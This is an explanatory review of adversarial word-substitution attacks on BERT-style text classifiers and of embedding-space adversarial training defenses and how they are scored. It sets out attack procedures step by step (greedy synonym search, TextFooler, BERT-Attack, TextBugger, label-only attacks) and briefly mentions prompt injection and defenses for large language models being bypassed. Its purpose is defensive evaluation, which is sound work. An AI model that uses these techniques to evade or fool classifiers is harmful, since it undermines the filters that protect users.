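# Benchmarking defenses against adversarial word substitution in text classifiers

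## How word-substitution attacks work and how defenses are scored

A text classifier is a program that assigns text to one of a fixed set of categories. Examples include spam filters and tools that flag toxic comments or sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Most research on attacking text classifiers concerns neural networks, particularly versions of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that researchers train further ("fine-tune") for a particular task.

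These models often classify more than 90% of ordinary test texts correctly, but small changes of wording can make them err. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which describes a software library for finding such changes, gives the example of a BERT-based classifier that rated "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. When "spotless" replaced "perfect", the classifier rated the phrase as negative with 100% confidence. A word-substitution attack searches systematically for such swaps, replacing words with near-synonyms until the classifier's answer changes while a human reader's would not. A defense is any change to the model, its training or its handling of inputs that is meant to make this search fail.

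### The attacker's task

A neural classifier first turns each word, or piece of a word, into an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents it. The network then uses the embeddings to compute one raw score per category, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. For example, logits of 2.3 for "positive" and 0 for "negative" become probabilities of 0.91 and 0.09. The category with the highest probability is the predicted label.

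The attacker starts with a synonym set for each word, meaning the list of replacements allowed for it. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, state the rest of the task as two conditions:

F(X_adv) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X_adv, X) ≥ ε

Here X is the original text, X_adv the altered text, F the classifier, Sim a measure of similarity between two texts, and ε the lowest similarity the attacker accepts. Because an attack searches through hundreds of candidate texts, it isn't practical for a human to judge each one, so Sim is usually computed with another model. The common choice is the Universal Sentence Encoder, which turns each text into a vector. Sim is then the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

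This is an imperfect proxy for meaning. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people whether the word swaps made by Jin and colleagues' TextFooler attack preserved meaning. The average answer was 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, below the 4 ("agree") that the researchers required. In one film review, TextFooler had changed "riveting" to "baffling" and "romantic ride" to "sappy motorbike". When the researchers tightened the similarity thresholds to match human judgement and added a grammar checker, the attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Some of the "errors" that attacks cause may therefore be texts whose correct label has changed.

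### A greedy attack, step by step

Most attacks that researchers use to test defenses are greedy, meaning that they take the best single step available and never undo it. They are also score-based, meaning that the attacker can send texts to the model and see the class probabilities or logits it returns.

Suppose a classifier gives the review "The plot is thin but the cast is superb" a 0.91 probability of being positive. The attacker first removes each word in turn and reruns the classifier to find which words that prediction depends on. The review, the classifier and all the probabilities, including those below, are invented.

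| Word removed | Probability of "positive" | Drop from 0.91 |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| cast | 0.84 | 0.07 |
| plot | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| thin | 0.97 | −0.06 |

Words such as "the" and "but" also get a score, but the attack skips them because replacing them tends to break the grammar. "Superb" ranks first. Suppose its synonym set has four words. The attacker tries each in the sentence, and the probability is 0.93 with "excellent", 0.81 with "marvellous", 0.74 with "splendid" and 0.62 with "terrific". None of these is below one half, so the label does not change. The attacker keeps "terrific", which gives the lowest probability, and moves on to "cast".

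The synonym set for "cast" contains "mould", "ensemble" and "troupe". "Mould" matches a different sense of the word, so the sentence with it fails the similarity check and is never sent to the classifier. With "terrific" already in place, "ensemble" gives 0.57 and "troupe" gives 0.44. Because 0.44 is below one half, the label flips to negative and the attack stops with "The plot is thin but the troupe is terrific". It used 16 queries: one for the original text, nine for the removals and six for the candidates.

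Greedy search saves queries, but it can miss substitutions that would succeed. Once it has settled on "terrific", for example, it never tries "splendid" with some other word for "cast", even though that combination might have worked. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) compared different searches over the same allowed substitutions in *Searching for a Search Method*. Against BERT on Yelp reviews, with replacements drawn from word embeddings, greedy search with words ranked by deletion succeeded on 33.7% of texts with an average of 189 queries. Particle swarm optimization, which evolves a population of altered texts, succeeded on 47.2% but needed 20,279 queries. So a text that survives a greedy attack may well have an adversarial version that a more thorough search would find.

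### TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and TextBugger

Four greedy attacks recur throughout the work on defenses. They differ mainly in where the replacements come from.

To replace a word, TextFooler takes its 50 nearest neighbors in a set of embeddings that pulls synonyms together and pushes antonyms apart. It drops candidates whose cosine similarity to the original word is 0.7 or less, then those with a different part of speech, then those that make the whole sentence too different from the original. If several of the remaining words flip the predicted label, it picks the one that keeps the text most similar to the original. On IMDB film reviews, Jin and colleagues used it to cut a fine-tuned BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing 6.1% of the words, with an average of 1,134 queries per review.

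PWWS (probability weighted word saliency) draws its synonyms from WordNet, a hand-built lexical database of English. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) also let it swap names of people, places and organisations for other names of the same type, picked from texts of other categories. PWWS ranks words differently from TextFooler. For each word, it finds the replacement that most lowers the correct class's probability, then weights that drop by the word's saliency, which is how much the probability falls when an "unknown" marker replaces the word. A word ranks high only if the prediction depends on it and a damaging replacement exists. On IMDB, the attack cut a convolutional network's accuracy from 86.55% to 5.50% while replacing 3.81% of the words.

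*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses the original BERT, which was pretrained partly to guess hidden words, to propose replacements that fit the sentence, instead of drawing them from a fixed synonym list. The attack ranks words by how much the correct label's logit falls when each one is hidden. It then feeds BERT the full sentence and takes the top predictions at each position as candidate replacements. No word is hidden at this step because a model that sees only "I like the" and a gap could as easily propose "dog" as "cat". BERT does not separate synonyms from antonyms, so for sentiment tasks the attack filters out antonyms with a dictionary. On IMDB, it reduced BERT's accuracy to 11.4% with an average of 454 queries, fewer than half as many as TextFooler used.

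The TextBugger attack only partly relies on word substitution. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) describes five ways to alter a word: insert a space, delete a letter, swap two neighbouring letters, replace a letter with one that looks similar or sits next to it on the keyboard ("foolish" becomes "fo0lish"), or replace the whole word with one of its five nearest neighbours in embedding space. The attack tries all five and keeps whichever lowers the model's confidence most. For long texts, it first ranks the sentences by the classifier's confidence in each one alone, then ranks the words inside them. The misspellings work because a garbled word often falls outside the model's vocabulary. There is no particular reason to expect a defense built around synonym lists to stop them, which matters when comparing TextBugger and TextFooler results.

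*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) still uses the same basic method as earlier attacks. It measures a word's importance by removing it and checking how the output changes, and it chooses replacements from the ten nearest neighbours in an embedding space.

### Scoring a defense

*Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) tested many defenses against the same attacks, using four measures that have become standard. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts that the model classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share of test texts that the model still classifies correctly after the attacker tries to change its answer. Attack success rate is the share of attempted texts on which the attack changes a correct answer to a wrong one. Query count is the average number of times the attacker calls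 the model per text; a higher count means the attack takes more work.

The first three are tied together by arithmetic, because an attacker has no reason to attempt a text that the model already gets wrong:

accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

Invented counts show why a reader needs more than one of them.

| | Undefended model | Defended model |
|---|---|---|
| Test texts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
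| Correct before the attack | 900 | 700 |
| Changed to a wrong answer | 600 | 420 |
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 70% |
| Attack success rate | 66.7% | 60% |
| Accuracy under attack | 30% | 28% |

The defense lowers the attack success rate, but the defended model is right less often than the undefended one, with or without an attacker. The defense has only reduced the number of correct answers the attacker can change. The equation holds exactly only when all the figures come from the same texts, and published figures don't always. For example, the BERT model that Jin and colleagues attacked scored 92.2% on the full IMDB test set but 90.9% in the table of attack results.

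Two errors distort accuracy under attack. It is too high when the search stops early and misses adversarial texts that exist, and too low when a loose similarity threshold admits "adversarial" texts that no longer mean what the original meant. Comparing defenses under one attack does not remove either error, but it does subject every defense to the same search procedure and threshold.

### Why no test can try everything

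The obvious remedy for a search that misses things is to try every combination, and the numbers rule it out. If a text has W words and each has T possible replacements, then each position offers T + 1 choices, counting the original word. As Yoo and colleagues note, that makes

(T + 1)^W − 1

altered texts. In the invented review, four replacements for each of the four content words would already give 5^4 − 1 = 624 texts, against the 16 queries that the greedy attack spent. Every further content word multiplies the total by five. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, counted the possibilities for real IMDB reviews, allowing each word at most eight neighbours and discarding those that made the text implausible. The median review had 10^31 variants and the worst case 10^271.

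A 40-word text with ten possible replacements for each word has about 4.5 × 10^41 possible versions. Limiting the attacker to four changed words reduces this to about 920 million, which is still far too many to run through a neural network for each of a thousand test texts.

### Measured robustness and proved robustness

Because nobody can check every variant of a text, claims about a defense come in two kinds. An empirical defense is reported to make specific attacks, run with specific settings, succeed less often, and the claim covers only those attacks and settings. Most defenses are empirical, including nearly all that train on altered texts or embeddings.

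A certified defense comes with a proof that, for a given text, no substitution in a stated set can change the model's correct answer. The proof covers all 10^31 variants without running them, either by bounding the network's output over the whole set or by a statistical argument about randomly altered copies. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the model classifies correctly and for which such a proof succeeds. It can understate robustness because, as Jia and colleagues point out, a model can resist every substitution even when their bound is too loose to prove it. For the same set of substitutions, the true worst-case accuracy is therefore at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under attack.

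*SAFER* (2020), a certified defense, defines robustness relative to a synonym table fixed in advance, so its guarantee does not cover an attacker who uses a different thesaurus. In their 2021 comparison, Li and colleagues object that all but one of the certified methods they considered assume the defender knows how the attacker generates synonyms, which no real defender can count on. The proofs remain valid, but a certificate and a score against TextFooler may concern different sets of texts.

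### Attacks that see scores and attacks that see only labels

The greedy procedure depends on changes in the model's scores. It prefers "terrific" to "splendid" because "terrific" gives a lower score (0.62 rather than 0.74). If the model returned only the label "positive", all four replacements for "superb" would look alike and the ranking by removal would be useless. Hiding the scores would therefore disrupt this procedure, though that may not make it an effective defense.

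Decision-based attacks need only the predicted label. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) describes one for text. The attack first replaces up to 30% of the words with random synonyms until the label flips. The result is usually clumsy, so the attack then restores original words one at a time, starting with those that most improve similarity to the source text, for as long as the label stays wrong. Finally, a genetic algorithm, which recombines and mutates a population of candidate texts, looks for better synonyms at the positions that remain changed. It ranks candidates by similarity to the source text, which the attacker can compute without the model, and uses the model only to check that the label is still wrong. *HQA-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and Ma, 2024) also flips the label first and repairs the text afterwards,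 but it uses fewer queries because it avoids going through the whole synonym set for each changed word.

A defense that blurs or flattens a model's scores can therefore do very well against TextFooler even though the same adversarial texts would still fool the model. Running a decision-based attack alongside the score-based one is an easy way to check for this.

### Standardized and adaptive attacks

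A standardized attack is the same attack, run with the same limits against every defense under comparison. Without one, comparisons between published results mean little. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris and colleagues found that TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than an earlier genetic algorithm's because its similarity constraint was looser. With the constraint held equal, the genetic algorithm's search was more successful. Defense papers also differed in their synonym sources, query budgets and caps on changed words, and the 2021 comparison fixed all of these in advance.

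An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted with knowledge of the particular defense. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), an influential study of image classifiers, defines it mainly by timing. The attacker builds the attack after the defense is completely specified, using everything known about it and constrained only by the threat model, the agreed rules about what an attacker may see and change. If the defender then modifies the defense, the attacker can adapt the attack again. A standardized attack can rank defenses, but it cannot show that one of them works, because a defense may disrupt only that attack. *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark for image classifiers, runs a fixed suite of attacks on every model and also accepts adaptive evaluations from outsiders, especially where the suite's output suggests that a score is too high.

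Image researchers came to insist on adaptive testing after a run of failed defenses. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, report that the share of new defenses whose makers had tried an adaptive attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then circumvented thirteen recent defenses from the leading machine-learning conferences, although most had come with an adaptive evaluation. One defense used an activation function that makes the model's output jump erratically, so that gradients, the slopes an attacker follows towards an error, became useless. The researchers estimated a smoothed slope from 20,000 small random changes to the image, and accuracy fell from 50.0% to 0.16%. Another defense flagged an image as adversarial if its logits shifted too much under added noise. The researchers made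 altered images whose logits matched those of an ordinary image from another class, and once they also averaged over the noise, accuracy fell to 0%. They used well-known tools but fitted each attack to the defense, which the original evaluations had failed to do. Because no single strategy broke all thirteen, they concluded that nobody can automate the design of such attacks. Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve defenses for large language models in the same way and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

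## Adversarial training on word embeddings: PGD, FreeLB and FreeLB++

The most direct way to make a classifier resist altered texts is adversarial training, which means training it on altered texts with their correct labels. Most work on defending language models uses some form of it, according to *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022). But finding the altered texts takes a lot of computation. TextFooler takes over a thousand queries per IMDB review, and a defender would have to run such a search on thousands of training texts, then run it again as the model changes.

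Embedding-space adversarial training changes word embeddings directly instead of searching for substitute words, so it needs no dictionary or similarity check. Embeddings can shift by any small amount in any direction. A defender with full access to the model can therefore calculate which small shift would most increase its error, add that shift to the embeddings, and train the model to answer correctly anyway. The shifted embeddings usually don't correspond to any word, and most of the disagreement over these methods is about how much that matters.

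### The objective and the ascent step

Training adjusts a model's parameters, written θ, to reduce its loss L, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label y. For classifiers the loss is usually the negative logarithm of that probability. A probability of 0.91 gives a loss of 0.09, and a probability of 0.44 gives 0.82. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training texts. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss in the neighbourhood of each text:

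min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(X + δ), y) ]

Here X is the table of embeddings for the text x, with one vector per word or word piece, f_θ is the classifier, and E is the average over the training data. The shift δ is a table of the same shape as X, and ‖δ‖ is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This norm can be at most ε, so the shifted embeddings lie in a ball around X. Researchers call this a min-max objective because it has a maximisation inside a minimisation.

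Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a large network, so trainers approximate it by climbing the loss in small steps:

δ_(t+1) = Π( δ_t + α · g_t / ‖g_t‖ )

The gradient g_t gives the direction in which a change to δ_t raises the loss fastest. Dividing it by its norm keeps only the direction, so every step has length α, the step size. The symbol Π stands for projection onto the ball. If the new shift is longer than ε, projection shrinks it to length ε without changing its direction; otherwise projection does nothing. Suppose ε is 0.1, the current shift has length 0.09, and a step of length 0.03 points the same way. The sum has length 0.12, so projection multiplies every entry by 0.1/0.12 to bring the length back to 0.1.

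### PGD training

The simplest method built on this step is called projected gradient descent (PGD), although its steps aim to raise the loss. Aleksander Madry and colleagues established it as a defense for image classifiers. For each batch of training texts, the trainer holds the model fixed and takes K ascent steps, each of which needs a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient. The trainer then adds the final shift to the embeddings and updates the parameters once to lower the loss with the shifted embeddings.

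The method uses only the last of these shifts to train the model. It needs the earlier ones to find the last, but discards what the network computed at them. Training with many ascent steps therefore takes several times as long as ordinary training.

### How FreeLB reuses the gradients

A backward pass that computes the gradient for the shift in the word embeddings can also compute the gradient for the model's parameters with almost no extra computation. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019), short for "free large-batch" training, therefore collects these parameter gradients instead of discarding them.

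1. Draw a small random shift δ_0.
2. Run the network on X + δ_0. Store the gradient for the parameters, and use the gradient for the shift to take one ascent step to δ_1.
3. Repeat from δ_1, δ_2 and so on, until there are K stored parameter gradients.
4. Average the K gradients and update the parameters once.

The model thus learns from K shifted versions of each text, ranging from a random shift to one near the worst case. This has the same effect as training on a batch K times larger, which is why the name includes "LB", for "large batch". An earlier method, FreeAT, also reused the gradients but updated the parameters after every ascent step, so each shift had been computed for a slightly outdated model. FreeLB avoids this by updating the parameters only after the last ascent step.

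Dropout, which switches off a random part of the network on each training pass, causes a similar mismatch, because each ascent step would increase the loss of a different network. Zhu and colleagues therefore keep the same units switched off throughout one ascent. This raised accuracy from 87.14% to 88.13% on RTE, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

### A method for ordinary accuracy

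Zhu and colleagues introduced FreeLB to test whether adversarial training improves accuracy on unaltered text, explicitly setting aside its security benefits. Adversarial training had reduced accuracy on unaltered images by as much as 10 to 15 percentage points, but earlier work on language had found improvements, as did the FreeLB experiments. In the table below, GLUE is a set of nine language-understanding tasks, ARC is a set of grade-school science questions, and RoBERTa is a more thoroughly trained relative of BERT.

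| Test | Ordinary fine-tuning | With FreeLB |
|---|---|---|
| GLUE overall score, BERT-base | 78.3 | 79.4 |
| GLUE overall score, RoBERTa-large | 88.5 | 88.8 |
| ARC-Easy, RoBERTa-large | 84.13% | 84.81% |
| ARC-Challenge, RoBERTa-large | 64.44% | 65.36% |
| CommonsenseQA (development set), RoBERTa-large | 77.56% | 78.81% |

The gains are small but consistent, and FreeLB also beat PGD and FreeAT on the GLUE development sets. Some researchers still use it for this purpose. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), which describes an entry in a logical reasoning contest, found that FreeLB stabilised training but scored exactly the same as a consistency penalty that needed less computation. The team dropped FreeLB when training the larger model because of the extra passes.

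Zhu and colleagues measured robustness to shifted embeddings, but not to word substitution. They took 2,000 ascent steps around each text and recorded the largest rise in loss. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, the median rise was 0.00061 for ordinary RoBERTa, 0.01282 after PGD training and 0.00014 after FreeLB. These figures show that FreeLB flattened the loss around the original embeddings and that PGD could make it steeper.

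### TA-VAT and InfoBERT

*TAVAT* (Li and Qiu, 2020), one of two variants that appeared in 2020, replaces FreeLB's random start with a stored one. The method, usually written TA-VAT, saves the last shift it computed for each word piece and starts from there when the same piece appears in another text. It also scales the shift separately for each word, so words with larger gradients can move farther, whereas FreeLB limits only the total shift for the whole text.

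*InfoBERT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) changes the training objective and leaves the ascent step as it is. One added term discourages the word vectors from carrying more information about the input than the task needs. Another ties the sentence vector to words that matter to the prediction but are not the easiest to exploit. The method identifies these words by the size of their gradients.

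Li and Qiu ran an early test of embedding-space training against word swaps. On IMDB, accuracy under TextFooler was 15.8% with TA-VAT and 13.6% without, but the attack had to change 17.3% of the words instead of 6.1% and used nearly twice as many queries. This suggested that the training made attacks more laborious without stopping many of them. However, the undefended figures are identical to those Jin and colleagues had already published, so the defended and undefended results probably come from separate experiments.

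### FreeLB++: no projection, more steps

In their 2021 comparison, Li and colleagues removed the projection from FreeLB, increased the number of ascent steps and called the result FreeLB++. They used 30 steps on AG News, a dataset of short news items classified by topic, and 10 on IMDB. The training procedure is otherwise the same as FreeLB's.

Removing the limit sounds as though it would let the shift grow without bound, but the step size still restrains it. The normalised gradient has length 1, so each step has length α. The length of a sum of two vectors is never more than the sum of their lengths, which gives

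‖δ_(t+1)‖ ≤ ‖δ_t‖ + α

Applying this to the first step, then to the second and so on up to step K gives

‖δ_K‖ ≤ ‖δ_0‖ + Kα

The shift can be at most as long as its starting size plus the number of steps, K, times the step size, α. It reaches that length only if every step points in the same direction as the starting shift. Li and colleagues give the bound as Kα, which leaves out the starting size.

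*Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) reports the default settings of TextDefender, the software library that Li and colleagues released with their comparison: an initial shift of 0.05, a step size of 0.03, five steps and a norm limit of 1. The shift is at most 0.05 + 5 × 0.03 = 0.20 after five steps and 0.95 after 30, both within the limit. Projection could first have an effect at step 32, when the bound reaches 1.01.

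With those defaults, a limit of 1 has no effect. So a model that TextDefender trains as "FreeLB" with the default five steps is effectively FreeLB++ with few steps, which complicates any comparison between models labeled FreeLB and FreeLB++.

The original FreeLB allowed larger perturbations than the FreeLB++ paper suggests. In the latter, Li and colleagues give 0.01 as a typical norm limit and cite the FreeLB paper, but that paper lists 0.01 for only one of the nine GLUE tasks and limits between 0.15 and 0.6 for the other eight. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) still uses a limit in that range for its FreeLB baseline, with three steps.

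On the film-review task SST-2, the original FreeLB limited the shift to 0.6 but took only two steps of 0.1. Following the gradient therefore contributed at most 0.2 to the shift's length, and the rest came from the random start. FreeLB++'s thirty steps of 0.03 can contribute up to 0.9. These numbers are only roughly comparable because they come from different models and texts, but they suggest that FreeLB++ differs from the original more in how much of the embeddings' movement is adversarial than in how far it lets them move.

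### The sweeps on AG News

Li and colleagues varied the norm limit for PGD and FreeLB and attacked each resulting model with TextFooler and BERT-Attack. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, in per cent. An undefended BERT in the same comparison scored 94.5% on clean text, 19.1% under TextFooler and 27.2% under BERT-Attack.

| Training and norm limit | Clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
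|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 0.01 | 94.9 | 21.8 | 31.5 |
| PGD, 0.1 | 95.3 | 43.6 | 45.1 |
| PGD, 1 | 95.2 | 45.2 | 45.3 |
| PGD, no limit | 95.2 | 45.2 | 45.3 |
| FreeLB, 0.01 | 95.4 | 30.5 | 43.6 |
| FreeLB, 0.1 | 95.5 | 36.1 | 40.0 |
| FreeLB, 1 | 94.9 | 45.8 | 42.5 |
| FreeLB, no limit | 94.9 | 45.8 | 42.5 |

The rows for a limit of 1 and for no limit are identical, as the bound predicts.

Against TextFooler, the larger limit clearly helps FreeLB, raising accuracy from 30.5% to 45.8%. Against BERT-Attack, accuracy stays between 40.0% and 43.6%. Each score comes from 1,000 randomly chosen texts, which gives it a sampling error of about 1.6 points, so the small changes under BERT-Attack may be due to chance. Li and colleagues write that clean accuracy and accuracy under attack both increase with the limit, but their FreeLB results support this only for accuracy under TextFooler, and clean accuracy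 is lowest at the largest limit.

One of the PGD entries also looks wrong. The paper reports 45.2% accuracy under TextFooler and an attack success rate of 55.3%, which together would require a clean accuracy of 101%. If the success rate is correct, PGD's accuracy under attack was between 42% and 43% at a limit of 1, and raising the limit above 0.1 did not improve it.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues dropped the projection and varied the number of steps. Clean accuracy peaked at five steps for both methods. Accuracy under attack peaked later, at 30 steps for FreeLB++ and 10 for PGD, and then declined. With 30 steps, FreeLB++ reached 51.5% under TextFooler, the highest in their AG News comparison. That is nearly six points above the table's figure for FreeLB without a limit, so at least some of the improvement seems to come from the additional steps.

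### What the explanation leaves open

Li and colleagues suggest that adversarial training explores the embedding space around each text. A few short steps cover only a small region, so strong attacks fall outside it. More steps cover a larger region and protect against more attacks. Past some point, however, the shifted embeddings no longer resemble the original text, and training on them makes the model worse at its real task.

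This explains a rise followed by a fall, but it doesn't explain why clean accuracy should peak at five steps and robustness at 30. If shifts become harmful once they stop resembling real text, they should harm both. The two kinds of accuracy may respond to different distances, but that would need its own explanation.

The different peaks for PGD and FreeLB++ may be less puzzling than they seem, because PGD trains the model only on the final shift, whereas FreeLB++ averages over the whole path, including the short early shifts. With the TextDefender defaults, a PGD shift after 10 steps is at most 0.35, and the bounds on the 30 shifts that FreeLB++ uses average about 0.49. By these bounds, the two methods train at more similar distances than their step counts suggest. Li and colleagues do not discuss this, and actual shifts may be much shorter than the bounds.

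The BERT-Attack result is the hardest to reconcile with the exploration account. BERT-Attack's replacements only have to suit the sentence, so they may well lie farther from the original word than TextFooler's near-synonyms. If so, exploring a larger region should help at least as much against BERT-Attack, yet FreeLB achieved almost all of its gain at the smallest limit. Another possible explanation for the gains is that the training merely disrupted the attacks' score-based search.

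### Shifted vectors and real words

Wang and Lin raise the main objection to all these methods, which is that perturbations in embedding space may not adequately represent real adversarial texts. An attacker can only choose among existing words, but the perturbed embeddings used in training rarely match the embedding of any real word.

Zhu and colleagues wrote that an adversary who can move embeddings freely is "strictly stronger" than one who must use text, because the first can make changes that no text can produce. That is true only if the free adversary can also make every change that the text adversary can. The training covers only changes within a ball of radius ε, and a word swap can move an embedding outside it. Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024) argue in *SemRoDe* that word-substitution attacks often do this.

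Word substitutions can easily move a text's embeddings outside the ball used in training. News items in AG News average 44 words, and the attacks in the 2021 comparison could change up to 30% of them, or about 13 words. If each swap moves one embedding by a distance d, the norm of the whole change is d × √13, or about 3.6d. A ball of radius 0.95 contains that change only if d is below about 0.26. The training shift can spread over all the words, and a shift of 0.95 spread evenly over 44 embeddings moves each by only about 0.14. Training thus prepares the model for small changes to many embeddings rather than the large changes to a few that an attacker makes.

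One response is to limit the perturbation to each word's embedding separately. *InfoBERT* defines adversarial texts this way, and *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) uses a separate limit for each token (the unit of text a language model reads) when training large language models. A per-word limit does not shrink as the text gets longer, but it still has to be large enough to reach another word's embedding.

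How far a given norm limit reaches depends on the model. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report that shifts of 0.001 to 0.002 in a small version of BERT are 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. They measured distance as the largest change in any single coordinate, which puts the nearest token about 0.03 away. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) uses the same measure on a toy classifier. There, a radius of 0.0001 was smaller than a typical one-letter typo, 0.001 reached the closest synonym pairs, and 0.005 overlapped with typical synonym distances. According to the paper, such distances are only a rough guide to how hard a substitution is to resist. The same norm limit may therefore cover synonyms in one model but not even typos in another.

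A large shift can also leave an embedding closest to its original token. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) looked up the nearest token to each adversarially shifted embedding and recovered the original tokens, even though the shifts had changed the vectors substantially. *Natural Language Understanding with Privacy-Preserving BERT* (2021) reports that even large random noise can leave an embedding closest to its own token. In BERT's 768-dimensional embedding space, a shift in an arbitrary direction brings an embedding little closer to any particular neighbour.

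Large enough perturbations do move the word vectors to other tokens, but often not to useful ones. Formento and colleagues ran FreeLB++'s ascent for about 30 steps with a step size of 5, far above the TextDefender default, and decoded the result. In a news item about Tiger Woods, "Next up could be" became "and [SEP] up xiao ko", where [SEP] is BERT's marker for the end of a passage. TextFooler changed "Top Ranking" to "Keynote Rank" in the same item. Formento and colleagues also found that the defense got worse when they trained with so many steps that tokens often changed, which agrees with the decline that Li and colleagues saw past the peak.

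Embedding-space training needs no synonym list, so the defender doesn't have to guess which synonyms an attacker will use. It uses gradients to perturb the embeddings, which works for any task and any network that uses embeddings. The perturbed vectors don't have to correspond to real words for this to help. If training keeps the model's prediction stable in many directions around a text, some of that stability may extend to real substitutions outside the perturbation ball.

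### How much of the robustness transfers

Experiments since 2021 suggest that FreeLB++ gives some protection against word substitution, though less than the AG News results implied. Formento and colleagues tested it on MR, a collection of single-sentence film reviews, using attacks with a looser similarity threshold than Li and colleagues used. For BERT, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 13.8% to 16.4%. It was practically unchanged under BERT-Attack (32.6% before, 32.4% after) and fell from 5.8% to 3.8% under TextBugger. RoBERTa gained more under TextFooler, from 12.0% to 20.0%. Formento and colleagues' own method trains on actual word substitutions and pulls the model's internal representations of original and altered texts together. When they trained BERT with it on TextFooler's substitutions, accuracy reached 39.0% under TextFooler and 44.6% under BERT-Attack, whose substitutions it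 had not seen. Because the method also adds a new training term, these results may not be due entirely to training on real words.

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) compared the two kinds of training more directly. They studied three kinds of models that score text. Retrievers and rerankers find and order passages for search engines, and reward models rate chatbot answers. One set of models trained on embeddings perturbed by a single PGD step, another on token swaps chosen using the gradient, and a third on crude edits such as deleted letters and duplicated words. The attacker then tried to raise the score of a bad text by swapping in words from a language model, much as BERT-Attack does, but without having to preserve the meaning. The table shows the average number of edits the attacker needed, with failed attacks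 counted as 512.

| Training | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 33.9 | 87.6 | 48.6 |
| PGD on embeddings | 36.2 | 90.9 | 65.8 |
| Gradient-suggested token swaps | 35.2 | 111 | 76.2 |
| Crude string edits | 38.5 | 115 | 71.4 |

PGD training made every model harder to attack with real words, so robustness learned on embeddings does transfer to text. Training on real edits usually helped more, and even crude edits beat PGD on all three models. None of the training methods stopped the attacker, which had a very large budget and succeeded more than 90% of the time in every case. PGD also improved the ordinary performance of the retriever and the reranker. Zhu and colleagues designed FreeLB for this purpose.

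Results for large language models are mixed. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) credits a 2024 method that trains on embedding attacks with considerable gains against attacks made of real text, using orders of magnitude less computation than searching for such text during training. *SecPO* (2026) reports less favourable results on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model processes. The researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with six configurations of embedding attack, varying where they applied the shift and how much computation they used to find it. Attacks on the resulting models succeeded between 2.2% and 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% for a model trained on a fixed set of text attacks. The researchers returned to text attacks for their remaining experiments, partly because real attackers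 can supply only text.

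## Training over synonym neighbourhoods: convex hulls and the Dirichlet ensemble

FreeLB++ and similar methods shift word embeddings in directions that rarely lead to a real word. A defender who has a list of likely substitutes can choose more realistic shifts. Two methods from 2020 and 2021, Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble (DNE) and Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC), train the classifier to answer correctly everywhere in the region between a word and its listed synonyms. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) presents both as a remedy for unrealistic embedding perturbations.

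The region is the convex hull of the synonyms' vectors, which is the set of all their weighted averages with nonnegative weights that sum to 1.

### Hull, box and ball

Suppose embeddings had only two coordinates and "film", "movie" and "picture" could replace one another, with "film" at (0, 0), "movie" at (4, 3) and "picture" at (3, 4). Their convex hull is the triangle with those corners, and its area is 3.5. The smallest box around them with sides parallel to the axes runs from 0 to 4 in both directions, so its area is 16. PGD and FreeLB use a ball centred on the original text. A ball centred on "film" needs a radius of 5 to reach the other two words, so its area is 78.5. Even the smallest circle that contains all three points has an area of about 20.

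Other words may lie in the extra space. The corner of the box at (4, 0) could be the vector for "camera", and the point (−4, −3) on the edge of the ball lies in the opposite direction from "movie". A model that must make the same prediction throughout the box or the ball may have to ignore differences its task requires. Shrinking the ball would avoid this, but "movie" and "picture" would then fall outside it.

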